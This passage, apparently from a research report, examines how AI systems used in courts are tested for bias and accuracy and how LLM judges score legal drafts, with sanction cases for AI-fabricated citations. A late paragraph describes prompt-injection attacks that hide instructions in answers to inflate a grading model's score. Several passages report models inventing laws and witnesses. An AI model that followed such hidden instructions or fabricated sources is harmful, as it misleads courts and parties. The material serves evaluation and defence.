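- Inconsistency is the rate of changed results, averaged over the labels.
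- Bias is a systematic shift in one direction. The researchers fitted the equation ln(months + 1) = case effect + *a* × attribute + error, which compares only versions of the same case. A value of *a* = 0.108 means a sentence about 11% longer, because e^0.108 is 1.114.
- Imbalanced inaccuracy means that the model's sentences are further from the real court's for one group than for another. If the court gave 150 months and the model gives men 100 and women 200, the model is biased, but its errors are balanced.

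Hu, Xue and colleagues tested 16 models released between January 2024 and January 2025, most of them small or medium-sized. The 15 tested at temperature 0 changed their results in 20.6% of cases on average, according to the paper's table (the text gives about 18%). The table below shows six of the models. A label counts as significant if chance alone would produce an effect that large less than 10% of the time.

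| Model | Results changed, temperature 0 | Results changed, temperature 1 | Labels with a significant effect, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 13.4% | 27.8% | 30 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 14.0% | 59.5% | 30 |
| Phi 4 | 17.3% | 76.5% | 39 |
| Nova Lite | 18.6% | 83.7% | 23 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 55.1% | 74.0% | 22 |
| LFM 40B | 58.8% | 78.6% | 12 |

Phi 4's rate of changed results more than quadrupled at the higher temperature, which made the models more random but not more prejudiced. The published rates include changes that would occur even if the same prompt were run twice, so they are poor evidence of bias.

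The bias measure is more convincing. The researchers made 96 comparisons per model, of which about 10 would be significant by chance at a 10% threshold. Fourteen of the 15 models, all except LFM 40B, clearly exceeded this, with significant effects for 19 to 39 labels. The calculation overstates the certainty because it treats the comparisons as independent, although they all draw on the same cases. Even so, chance is an unlikely explanation for a result like Phi 4's.

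The same table helps explain the odd finding that the more accurate models were also more biased. Hu, Xue and colleagues suggest that a model which learns from real judgments also learns their bias. That may be true, but random variation also makes a real effect harder to detect. LFM 40B was the least accurate model and one of the most erratic, so it could have been as biased as Phi 4 without the test detecting it. Phi 4's own count fell from 39 labels to 12 or 14 at temperature 1, depending on which of the paper's tables is right. Raising the temperature is therefore not a remedy for bias, since it would just make defendants' sentences more arbitrary.

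### Which way the bias runs

The next table converts some of JudiFair's published effects into percentage changes in the sentence.

| Model | Woman instead of man | Ethnic minority instead of Han | No savings instead of a million yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | +11.4% | −11.8% | −4.7% |
| Mistral NeMo | +8.1% | −13.1% | −12.0% |
| GLM 4 Flash | +5.7% | −8.7% | −11.1% |
| GLM 4 | −2.8% | +1.7% | −5.4% |
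| Phi 4 | −3.0% | not significant | −6.2% |
| LFM 7B | not significant | +3.9% | +8.3% |

Gemini's 11.4% is about four months on a three-year sentence. The models differ in which parties they assign those months to, so a court can't assume that a finding about one model holds for another.

Hu, Xue and colleagues conclude that the models tend to mirror known biases in real courts, citing leniency towards women and harsher sentences for people with rural household registration as examples. Their detailed results support neither example. At least six models gave women significantly longer sentences. The registration label distinguishes locals from people from other provinces, not rural from urban residents, and its significant effects are small and go in both directions.

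Work on jury decisions also suggests testing for both harsher and more lenient treatment of minorities. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* reports that models decided more consistently than human jurors but were still biased, particularly against White defendants. Testing only for harsher treatment of minorities would have missed the bias against White defendants.

Some JudiFair labels can serve as control swaps, although the researchers did not use them that way. Moving the crime from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. shortened GLM 4 Flash's sentences by 2.7% and Phi 4's by 1.6%, about half the size of the same models' gender effects. Some of what looks like gender bias could therefore be a general sensitivity to irrelevant details, which is also a defect in a judge. Describing the judge as having no savings instead of a million yuan made LFM 7B's sentences 40% shorter and Gemini Flash 1.5's 12% longer.

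The third measure, imbalanced inaccuracy, adds less than it seems to. Fourteen of 15 models showed it, but both versions of a case are compared with the same real sentence, and the models usually sentenced far too harshly. The average error was 65 months, or 219% of the real sentence, and an error above 100% is only possible if the sentence is too long. So whichever group gets the shorter sentence also gets the more accurate one. GLM 4, for example, gave shorter sentences to defendants without savings, and its error for them was about three months smaller. The measure would be more informative for a model whose errors went equally in both directions.

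Hu, Xue and colleagues found no improvement in newer models, but the models they compared came out within about a year of each other. JudiFair's results are therefore weak evidence about the models in use in December 2026.

### Right, wrong and unchanged

Courts may use a model to summarise a judgment or analyse evidence without asking it to decide the case. *TriBench-Ko* (2026) tests 13 models on such tasks in Korean law, with 1,414 yes-or-no questions in all. To test for demographic bias, the researchers changed a party's gender, nationality, regional origin or social and economic status in a real decision. For both the original and the changed version, the model had to judge whether a statement, such as a summary, was correct, and it passed only if it was right both times.

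A model can fail this test without any bias, by being wrong both times. The published figures make it possible to separate the two kinds of failure. GPT-5.4 was right about both versions in 80.8% of cases, and 85.2% of its individual answers were right. A case with one right answer adds half a case to the second figure and nothing to the first, so the share of such cases is:

2 × (85.2% − 80.8%) = 8.8%

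The remaining 10.4% were wrong both times. The last column below shows how often two runs of the same prompt disagreed on a separate set of questions.

| Model | Right for both versions | Right for only one | Wrong for both | Identical runs that disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.8% | 8.8% | 10.4% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.7% | 9.8% | 10.5% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.8% | 5.8% | 20.4% | 0.3% |
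| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 10.4% | 16.3% | 2.0% |
| Midm 2.0 Base | 65.1% | 7.0% | 27.9% | 0.9% |

For all five models, swapping the party's identity changed the answer much more often than repeating the same prompt did, so random variation is not the main cause of the changes. Without a control swap, the cause could be the edit itself rather than the identity. In more than half of each model's failures, the model was wrong about both versions, so the swap isn't needed to explain them.

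The gender swaps had the lowest scores. GPT-5.4 answered 65% of those questions correctly, compared with 90% for nationality and 100% for social and economic status. Each figure is probably based on only 10 or 20 answers, and the cases chosen for the gender swaps may have been harder.

The pass mark in *TriBench-Ko* combines accuracy and fairness in one score, since a model has to be both right and consistent. Another way is to take the harmonic mean of accuracy *A* and the share of unchanged answers *U*:

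combined score = 2*AU* / (*A* + *U*)

This can make a useless model look better than it is. A.X-3.1-Light answered "yes" to every question, so no swap could change its answer. With *U* = 1 and *A* = 0.5, it would score 0.67. It treats the parties equally but accepts every false summary. A court choosing a tool should therefore ask for both figures separately.

### Public opinion as an outside influence

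The same method can test influences other than identity. Xie, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety in Judicial AI*, tested whether public anger changes the compensation that models award to workers. They took 10,000 Chinese labour cases from 2019 to 2021 and removed the courts' reasoning and rulings. Five models decided the cases twice, first under instructions to apply labour law strictly and then with statistics about comments on Douyin, a Chinese video platform. These statistics included the number of comments on a topic and the share that were negative.

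The table shows how far the awards were above the real ones on average.

| Model | Without public opinion | With public opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Farui-plus | 85% | 287% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82% | 165% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52% | 78% |
| ChatGLM 4 9B | 126% | 146% |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 40% | 48% |

All five averages rose, but most of Farui-plus's increase comes from one of the nine occupational groups, which count equally in each average. For elementary occupations, such as cleaning, its figure rose from 37% to 1,568%. Without that group, its average rises only from 91% to 127%. For service and sales workers, its awards moved closer to the real ones, from 416% above to 66% above.

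Xie and colleagues also report a ratio that divides the error with public opinion by the error without it, but the percentages in the table are a better guide because the ratio can be large even when both errors are small. For Farui-plus, the ratio averages 560. If a court awarded 10,000 yuan, and the model awarded 10,001 yuan at first and 10,560 yuan after seeing the statistics, the ratio would be 560 even though the second award is less than 6% too high.

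The second prompt apparently added the statistics and also replaced the original judicial context, so the change in instructions may explain part of the rise. A control with equally detailed but irrelevant statistics, such as weather figures, would help separate the effect of the statistics from that of the new instructions.

### When a difference is lawful

An identity-swap test assumes that changing a party's identity should not change the result, but the law sometimes requires a different result. Article 49 of China's Criminal Law rules out the death penalty for a woman who is pregnant at the time of trial. Under Article 72, a court must grant probation to pregnant women, minors and people aged 75 or over who meet the conditions, but it can choose whether to grant it to other offenders who meet them. A model that treats a pregnant defendant differently may be applying these articles.

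Relevance can also depend on the offence. A defendant's job is normally irrelevant to a theft, but it can determine whether taking money counts as bribery by an official. Hu, Xue and colleagues therefore left out crimes by officials when they changed occupation or education, and kept defendants' ages between 18 and 74. Testers need a list of such exclusions and limits for each attribute and type of case, and a lawyer should draw it up.

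Some attributes have no legal effect themselves but suggest facts that do. In China, intermediate courts try cases that could lead to life imprisonment or death. A model told that a higher court is hearing the case may infer that the crime was more serious than described. Phi 4's sentences were 2.6% longer for an intermediate court and 6.7% longer for a high court. Similarly, a thief with a million yuan in savings could have repaid the victim, and a model might count the failure to do so against him. These inferences can still be errors, but they differ from prejudice against a group and need a different remedy.

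### Names and implausible facts

Some testers change a party's name instead of stating an attribute. This looks more natural, but one name signals several attributes. Replacing a typical Han name with a typical Uyghur one suggests a different ethnicity, religion and home region, and perhaps a different first language. If the generated result changes, the tester can't tell which of these caused it. Using many names for each group reduces the influence of any particular name but does not separate ethnicity from religion.

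Stating the attribute avoids this problem but could make the effect larger in the test than in ordinary use. Judgments don't normally mention the presiding judge's sexual orientation, for example, so a model may treat it as relevant because someone included it.

A swap can also contradict the rest of the file. If the tester moves a burglary from a city to a village, the description may still mention the underground station next door. JudiFair deals with this by telling the model to follow the inserted sentence if the two conflict, which draws even more attention to the attribute. Other swaps change the law that applies. Article 236 of the Criminal Law defines rape as a crime against women, so changing the victim to a man requires a different charge. A person should read a sample of the altered cases before anyone interprets the results.

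### Past judgments as a standard

Comparing a model's results with real judgments, as in the tests of applicability, does not reveal bias that the courts share. Suppose courts have sentenced locals to 10 months and outsiders to 12 for the same theft. A model that copies this pattern gets a perfect accuracy score. A model that gives everyone 10 months is off by two months for every outsider, so it scores worse even though it treats both groups equally.

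*Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* argues that models trained on past judgments inherit the bias in them and sometimes amplify it. An identity-swap test can detect inherited bias because it compares the model's outputs with each other and doesn't need a real judgment as a reference. For the same reason, it can't determine whether 10 months or 12 is the right sentence, which requires a legal argument about the offence.

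### Why the test cannot clear a single document

An identity-swap test measures how a system behaves on average, with a particular model, prompt and set of cases. The average difference can be zero even if the model adds three months for outsiders charged with theft and takes off three months for outsiders charged with fraud. A finding about prison sentences is also weak evidence about damages, and a model update can make all the results out of date.

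A court could instead test the case it is deciding. Suppose it runs the case file through the model 50 times with the real defendant and 50 times with the attribute changed. The average sentences are 12.4 and 12.1 months, and the standard deviation within each set is 3 months. The difference is 0.3 months, with a margin of error of about 1.2 months. The model might therefore add up to 1.5 months because of the defendant's identity, or subtract up to 0.9. Reducing the margin to 0.3 months would take about 770 runs of each version.

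Even then, the court would know only how this one attribute of the defendant tends to affect the model's output. The judge's draft comes from a single run. If its proposed sentence is 15 months, the extra time could be due to chance, the defendant's identity or both, and further runs cannot show which. The judge still has to decide whether the facts and the law justify 15 months.

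## Using language models to score both criteria

Each check above tests for one kind of fault. Many benchmarks, including CaseGen, use an LLM judge to score the whole text.

### How CaseGen's judge marks a text

Li and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge. To mark a defence statement, it receives the plaintiff's claim, the real defence statement as a reference answer, the generated statement and the criteria. It then has to:

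1. compare the generated text with the reference answer and explain its shortcomings
2. give each criterion a whole-number score from 1 to 10, with a reason
3. work out an overall score from 1 to 10.

The prompt instructs the model to mark strictly and describes each two-point band. A text with obvious legal errors or harmful content scores 1 or 2, a generally acceptable text scores 5 or 6, and one close to the reference answer scores 7 or 8. The prompt suggests 8 for the reference answer, so only a text much better than the real document can score 9 or 10. There is no rule for how much each criterion counts towards the overall score.

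The judge doesn't receive the evidence that the drafting model was given. If a generated defence relies on a receipt that the real lawyer ignored, the judge can't check whether the receipt exists.

The 2025 results are now mainly of historical interest because the nine models tested were all released by the end of 2024. The models wrote texts for four tasks, and 35 of the 36 average scores were below 6. The exception was Qwen2.5-72B, which averaged 6.19 on legal reasoning. Li and colleagues say that scores below 6 fail to meet basic standards, but their prompt describes 5 as generally acceptable. Six averages are 5 or higher, all for legal reasoning. The results table gives only overall scores, so it doesn't show how any model did on legal accuracy or ethicality.

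### What a correlation of 0.75 means

To validate the judge, three legal experts scored 600 texts that three models had written for 50 cases and four tasks, without knowing which model had written each text. Agreement among the experts was moderate, with a kappa of 0.428 to 0.539 depending on the task. Li and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.75 between the judge and the experts and call the judge a reliable alternative for large-scale evaluation.

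Spearman's correlation compares two rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. Kendall's correlation counts pairs instead. It subtracts the pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders from those they put in the same order, and divides by the number of pairs. The published average scores produce these rankings:

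| Task | Experts' ranking | Judge's ranking | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence statement | Qwen, Claude, GPT | Qwen, Claude, GPT | 1 | 1 |
| Trial facts | Claude, GPT, Qwen | Claude, Qwen, GPT | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| Legal reasoning | Qwen, Claude, GPT | Qwen, Claude, GPT | 1 | 1 |
| Judgment result | Qwen, GPT, Claude | Qwen, Claude, GPT | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| Average | | | 0.75 | 0.667 |

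The averages match the published figures exactly. The same calculation also gives the published Pearson correlation of 0.726, which uses the scores instead of the ranks. So the 0.75 comes from ranking three models four times, not from comparing 600 pairs of scores. The judge's averages also cover all 500 cases, while the experts' cover only 50.

This is still some evidence that the judge can rank systems. If it had ranked the models at random, the average correlation would have been 0.75 or more only 2.5% of the time, assuming the four tasks are independent. But the rankings depend on small differences. The experts' average scores for the three models on legal reasoning are within 0.24 points of each other, and if two adjacent models had swapped places in that ranking, the average correlation would have been 0.625.

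The result is little evidence of how accurately the judge scores a single document. If its score for one text is typically off by 2 points in either direction, most of these errors cancel out over 500 texts, leaving an error of about 0.09 points in the average. The judge could therefore rank systems well and still give a sound draft a 4 and a faulty one an 8.

The judge can also rank systems correctly but score them all too low. For judgment results, the experts' averages were between 5.6 and 6.0, while the judge's were between 3.9 and 4.5. With a pass mark of 5, all three models would pass on the experts' averages and fail on the judge's.

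Li and colleagues don't report separate agreement for legal accuracy or ethicality. This matters because agreement can vary by criterion. In *AppellateGen*, the benchmark for appeal judgments, four legal experts reviewed 50 cases, and their correlation with the model judge was 0.77 for the verdict, 0.63 for the application of law and 0.45 for the facts. GPT-4o may also be a poor choice for Chinese law. In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026), a test on 200 Chinese cases, it agreed less with three legal experts than the much smaller Qwen3-32B did.

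### The case for using a model

Li and colleagues paid the experts $385.20 to rate 600 texts. At that rate, having three experts rate all 18,000 texts from the nine models would have cost about $11,600, and each new model would add about $1,300. The pay came to about 21 cents per rating, which would hardly cover looking up every citation. A language model judge can score all the texts in the same way and repeat the test when a new model comes out.

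A language model judge can also detect problems that a database lookup can't, such as a draft that never addresses the plaintiff's main argument or a ruling that contradicts the reasoning.

The older automatic alternative is to measure how similar the text is to the reference answer. In CaseGen, ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording, had a correlation of 0.375 with the experts, and BERTScore, which compares meaning, had 0.25. These figures depend on the same three models, but other studies had similar results. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of automatic grading, cites a test on legal summaries in which lawyers' scores correlated with ROUGE at 0.13 to 0.21 and with BERTScore at 0.07. In another test, on analyses of case law, the model with the highest ROUGE score had the highest rate of unsupported citations. LLM judges don't always do better, though. On summaries of Swiss court decisions,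 an LLM judge and ROUGE-L both had a correlation of 0.26 with experts.

Language-model judges do well when a question has one official answer. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested one on questions about legislation, and it agreed with human raters on 88.3% of the answers. It passed about 3% of the wrong answers and rejected 15% of the right ones. The raters were two of the researchers, who relied on the official answers and were not necessarily lawyers.

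### What the reference answer leaves open

A court's reasoning has no single official answer, and CaseGen's judge model has no statute database. If the real judgment in a rent dispute cites Article 577 of the Civil Code and the generated one also cites Article 584, on the amount of damages, the real judgment doesn't show whether Article 584 exists, is in force or applies. The judge model has to rely on what it learned in training, so it may penalise a valid citation or accept an invented one.

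*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025) compares GPT-4o's marking with that of a real examining committee. Three models took the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes about public contracts. Each wrote a judgment, and the committee marked all three. GPT-4o then marked them using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| Model that wrote the judgment | Legal provisions, out of 30: committee | Legal provisions, out of 30: GPT-4o | Total, out of 100: committee | Total, out of 100: GPT-4o |
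|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 28 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 28 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 0 | 28 | 8 | 85 |

The criterion for provisions asked whether the cited laws exist, are necessary and apply to the case. The committee found provisions that were misapplied or did not exist, such as an invented Article 514(4) of the Public Procurement Law, but GPT-4o gave every text nearly full marks on this criterion. GPT-4o also gave Bielik 15 out of 20 for the construction of its judgment, while the committee gave it 1. The judgment had no complete header and was dated before the appeal it decided.

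The study covers only three texts, all on the same exam question, and its judge model dates from 2024, so it is weak evidence of how often newer judge models fail. But it does show that a judge model given detailed criteria and a correct solution can still miss basic errors that a lookup or a comparison of dates would catch.

### Averages and gates

To pass the Polish exam, a candidate needs at least 50 points and no fundamental errors. Good marks elsewhere can't offset a fundamental error. CaseGen has no such requirement. Its prompt includes an instruction to give a very low overall score for obvious errors, but this works only if the judge model detects the errors and follows the instruction.

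The example below uses invented scores for three drafts of a court's reasoning and gives equal weight to CaseGen's five criteria for this task. The gate requires that every cited provision exists and that no sentence judges a party by their group.

| Draft | Issues in dispute | Legal accuracy | Coherence | Completeness | Ethicality | Average | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain, no serious fault | 7 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 7.2 | Pass |
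| B: one of twelve provisions is invented | 9 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8.6 | Fail |
| C: one sentence insults migrant workers | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 8.2 | Fail |

Draft A, the only usable one, has the lowest average score. Stricter marking would not solve this, because B and C would still average 7.4, ahead of A, even if the judge gave B the lowest possible score for legal accuracy and C the lowest for ethicality.

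A gate should rely on the database lookup and clause-by-clause screening described earlier, which check each provision and sentence separately, rather than on the judge's score for a criterion. A judge could reasonably give B a 7 for legal accuracy because eleven of its twelve provisions are real, even though the other is not.

Gates can produce errors too. If a lookup wrongly rejects 1% of real provisions, it will stop about 11% of sound drafts that cite twelve provisions. A draft that fails a gate should therefore go to a person instead of being rejected automatically. Gates also work badly for judging applicability, because competent lawyers can disagree about it. Scores are more useful for that, once a draft has passed the gates.

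Average ethicality scores can also obscure differences between systems, because most drafts contain nothing prejudiced. Suppose two systems each write 500 texts, and the first produces one prejudiced text while the second produces ten. If clean texts score 9 and prejudiced ones score 1, the systems average 8.98 and 8.84, a difference of only 0.14 points. Reporting the number of prejudiced texts would make the tenfold difference obvious.

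Prejudiced texts are rare, so a useful test of the judge model has to include many of them on purpose. It should also separate prejudice from the other parts of CaseGen's definition of ethicality, since a draft can lose marks for unreasonable reasoning alone.

### Giving the judge a record of the law

Developers can give the judge information it lacks, such as a record of which laws have replaced others. Shah and colleagues tested what happens when that record has gaps. They used 48 internet technical standards that had been replaced by newer ones, because the publisher keeps an exact list of replacements. Each judge saw an answer that cited the old standard, along with the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new standards.

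When the record was correct, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations, as a simple lookup would. The researchers then deleted half the entries, so the record listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

| Judge | No record | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
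|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with none. Gemini had worked out 23 of the replacements from the documents, but it accepted all but one of the outdated citations when the record listed them as "in force". Even when the record used the literally true wording "No replacement recorded", the judges caught far fewer errors than they did without a record.

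The warning greatly helped three of the judges but also brought back false alarms. The test included 48 standards that newer ones had amended but not replaced. When given no record, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of these. It flagged none with the unqualified record and 8 with the warning.

It seems better to run the lookup separately and have the judge read the documents without seeing the result. In this test, the lookup would catch the 24 replacements still in the record and Gemini would catch 23 of the others, for a total of 47. Gemini caught only 25 when it was given the incomplete record. But without a record, Gemini wrongly flags 6 of the 48 amended standards.

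Statutes may be harder because legislatures often amend single articles, and a replacement law can look very different from the old one. The judges in this test were also given the newer document, which a court's checker would first have to find.

### Detailed marking schemes

Another way to improve a judge is to tell it exactly what to look for. *PLawBench* has about 12,500 marking items for 850 questions, and writing each question with its answer and marking scheme took about three hours on average.

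One published example concerns a couple who divorced on paper, kept living together and won a lottery. A language model grading without the marking scheme gave one answer 76.5 out of 80. With the scheme, the same answer got 49 because it omitted the reason for the divorce, part of the analysis and Article 303 of the Civil Code, on dividing jointly owned property. The researchers chose this example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how large the difference usually is.

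To choose a judge, they compared three models' scores with those of legal experts on at least 10% of the questions in each area of law. Three experts scored each answer. The table gives the Pearson correlations.

| Judge | Case analysis | Document drafting | Consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.809 | 0.715 | 0.861 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.814 | 0.710 | 0.469 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.614 | 0.749 | 0.847 |

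No judge was best at everything, so a good result on one legal task doesn't justify using the same judge for another. The researchers chose Gemini, which also scored its own answers. These figures come from comparing scores for individual answers, so they are more informative than CaseGen's 0.75, but they don't measure how well the judge detects wrong citations.

*PLawBench* does report a separate score for statutes in its case analysis task. GPT-5.2 earned 66% of the marks overall but only 49% of the marks for statutes. However, the items in the lottery example award points for citing the articles the experts expected. Under a scheme like this, an answer that also cites an invented article would lose points only if there were a penalty for doing so.

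*LexRubric* (2026) uses smaller items that the judge marks as met or not met. Of its 12,337 items, 3,947 concern legal accuracy. On 50 tasks, according to Nagl, the judge agreed with experts at a kappa of 0.59. Three experts worked in turn on each task's reference answer and items, at a total cost of $132 to $221 per task. That is reasonable for a benchmark that many developers will use, but expensive for checking a single draft.

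Nagl concludes that the most effective way to improve a model's agreement with human graders is to give it a marking scheme written for the task. In *GradeLegal*, one of the studies he reviews, GPT-5's agreement with an instructor on 16 German public law scripts rose from 0.58 to 0.91 when it received both a marking scheme and a sample solution. The same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement, so developers still have to test each model they use for grading.

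### Where judges and lawyers disagree

Lawyers also disagree with each other, and an LLM judge that matches the majority may miss a serious objection. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) had three examiners and 26 models mark 15 answers to questions from a mock Thai bar exam. In three answers, the candidate reached the right result about a company director's authority but never cited section 1023/1, the exception for people who act in good faith. One examiner gave these answers 1 or 2 out of 10, and the other two gave them 6 to 8.

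The official marking rules don't settle which view is right. Twenty-two of the models scored close to the more lenient examiners, and none consistently scored like the strict one. But the researchers examined explanations for these answers from three leading models, and every explanation identified the missing section. The list of faults is therefore more useful than the score for checking a draft, because a court that read only the scores would see acceptable work and not learn that a decisive provision was missing.

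High agreement between language-model judges doesn't prove they are right either. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested three model judges on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models agreed with each other much more than three human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09 for comprehensiveness, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their correlations with the average human score were only 0.16 to 0.33.

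The judges' correlations with the human scores are low partly because the human scores are unreliable. If one annotator's scores have a reliability of 0.09, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23. Even a perfect judge would then be expected to reach a correlation of only about 0.48, the square root of 0.23. The low correlations therefore don't show that the judges are bad, but they don't justify replacing the annotators either. The judges matched the human labels 96% to 98% of the time on the much simpler question of whether something occurred in a text.

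Language-model judges may also do worse on AI-written texts, which courts would most want them to check. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German case solutions, the model judge's assessments of whether the result was correct had a correlation with lawyers' assessments of 0.76 for solutions written by people and 0.62 for those written by models. A judge validated on student essays therefore needs to be tested on generated drafts before a court uses it to check them.

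Showing the judge both texts at once may make it easier to tell which of two systems writes better. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), models wrote legal work at three intended levels of quality. According to Nagl, attorneys' rankings had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended order when they compared pairs, but only 0.15 when they scored each text with a marking scheme. GPT-5.4 also did better with pairs, at 0.38 against 0.20. But the better of two drafts may still be unusable, since both may cite an invented law.

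The text being scored can also contain instructions that change the scoring model's output. Nagl cites tests on graders with marking schemes in which attacks that hid instructions in the answers succeeded 56.9% of the time on average. A generated judgment might quote a party's submission that contains such an instruction, and the scoring model could follow it and raise the score. This would not affect a database lookup, which only compares citations with records.

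## How courts use and regulate these checks

Several people handle an AI-generated document before it affects the outcome of a case, and each is well placed to catch different errors. A party or lawyer drafts it, the opponent reads it, a clerk checks it, and a judge relies on it or signs it.

| Person | Errors they can catch best | What often stops them |
|---|---|---|
| Drafter | All errors of law, and facts that contradict the client's file | Lack of time, or no access to a legal database |
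| Opponent | Sources that don't support the other side's argument, and omitted exceptions | No lawyer, or no reason to question a source that helps them |
| Clerk | Invented citations, old versions of a law, misquotations | Too many filings, and no knowledge of facts outside the file |
| Judge | Provisions that don't fit the facts, and prejudiced wording | Trust that somebody has already checked the rest |

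Nobody listed in the table is likely to notice that a party's identity changed the result, because usually only the drafter knows which model and prompt to rerun.

When the drafter skips the check, the work passes to the opponent, the clerk and the judge. Liu and colleagues point out that courts agree these people are badly placed to do it.

### Errors that got past the drafter

In January 2026, the plaintiffs in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over the advance payment of legal fees, filed a brief with fictitious citations and invented quotations. Their lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and led its trial of an AI search tool, Perplexity Enterprise. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he used the tool to draft and condense arguments and left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal.

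The opponents found the errors within five days. The plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected brief the next day, but he had only removed the quotation marks around false statements of law. For example, the judge wrote in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026) that the corrected brief still cited a real decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for a principle about the financial interests of company directors and other fiduciaries that the decision doesn't contain.

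This "correction" made the error harder for software to find. *Perconti* exists, so a database lookup would accept it, and string matching has nothing to compare once the quotation marks are gone. Only a test of whether the case supports the claim could catch the error, and automatic checkers still make many mistakes on such tests. Will held that a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to verify to a paralegal, much less to an AI program. Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* reports that in November the court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 and did not penalise the firm.

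In a New Mexico murder appeal, the defence lawyer gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and expected "a bulletproof summary". The brief he filed contained police testimony that nobody had given and witnesses who did not exist. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, a Reuters story from September 2026, reports that the state's supreme court fined him $5,000, held him in contempt and said it would refer him to the disciplinary board. Even a perfect citation checker would have missed these errors, because they concerned the facts. Catching them would have required searching the trial record for each witness's name and each quoted answer. The client, who is serving a life sentence, had to continue his appeal with a new lawyer.

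In England, a police officer used Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's personal statement from a transcript of interviews with the victim's mother. He told Copilot to aim for the highest sentence and to make the judge weep. The Court of Appeal refused to let the offender challenge his four-year sentence, but held that no officer should prepare a witness statement in this way. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) summarises the case from a Guardian report. A statement like this could pass every check on citations and wording because it doesn't have to cite any law or insult anyone.

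It may also be impossible to prove that AI caused an error. On December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, in which a criminal appeal brief cited two nonexistent cases. The lawyer could not explain the citations and denied using generative AI to write that part. The court struck the citations and the arguments based on them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel. It did not determine where the citations came from, because a lawyer must verify them either way. *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (Newsroom America, 2026) found that a tracker of AI incidents had nevertheless listed the case as an AI incident. The Nebraska approach is the practical one for a court's own checks, so a clerk should look up the citations in every brief, whether or not the text looks AI-generated.

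### What an error costs

The fine is often the smallest part of the penalty. At the end of 2025, a Chicago court ordered a lawyer to pay $10,000 and the law firm $49,500 towards the opponent's fees. Their brief had misrepresented the law fourteen times, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. A federal judge in New York ended a case because of one lawyer's filings and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Ending a case also punishes the client, who may not have known how the lawyer worked.

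Courts are more lenient with lawyers who admit AI errors early. In August 2026, a federal judge in Delaware declined to sanction a lawyer who had disclosed his own AI errors and understood how serious they were (Choe-Groves, 2026). In February, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined another lawyer $2,500 and wrote that the penalty would probably have been lighter if she had been more forthcoming.

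The opponent is a useful check only if they read the sources themselves, since two parties who rely on similar tools may accept the same mistakes. *'This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario'* (Amir, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge removed the lawyers on both sides of a dispute after finding that both had used AI to argue it.

### How many filings are affected

Liu and colleagues found over 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations by combining their own search with a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris. The database had grown to 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

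Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database lists court decisions, not filings. It includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, such as an invented citation, argument or exhibit. It leaves out mere allegations, with some exceptions that Charlotin calls a judgment call. It also omits errors that nobody noticed and errors that a judge noticed but did not mention. A large proportion of the entries do not involve sanctions. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries on October 12, of which 587 involved lawyers. The database recorded a professional sanction in only 116 of those 587. Where it gave a dollar figure, the median was $3,000.

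National counts use other definitions. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments in England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. A barrister's tracker, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 UK cases in October, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

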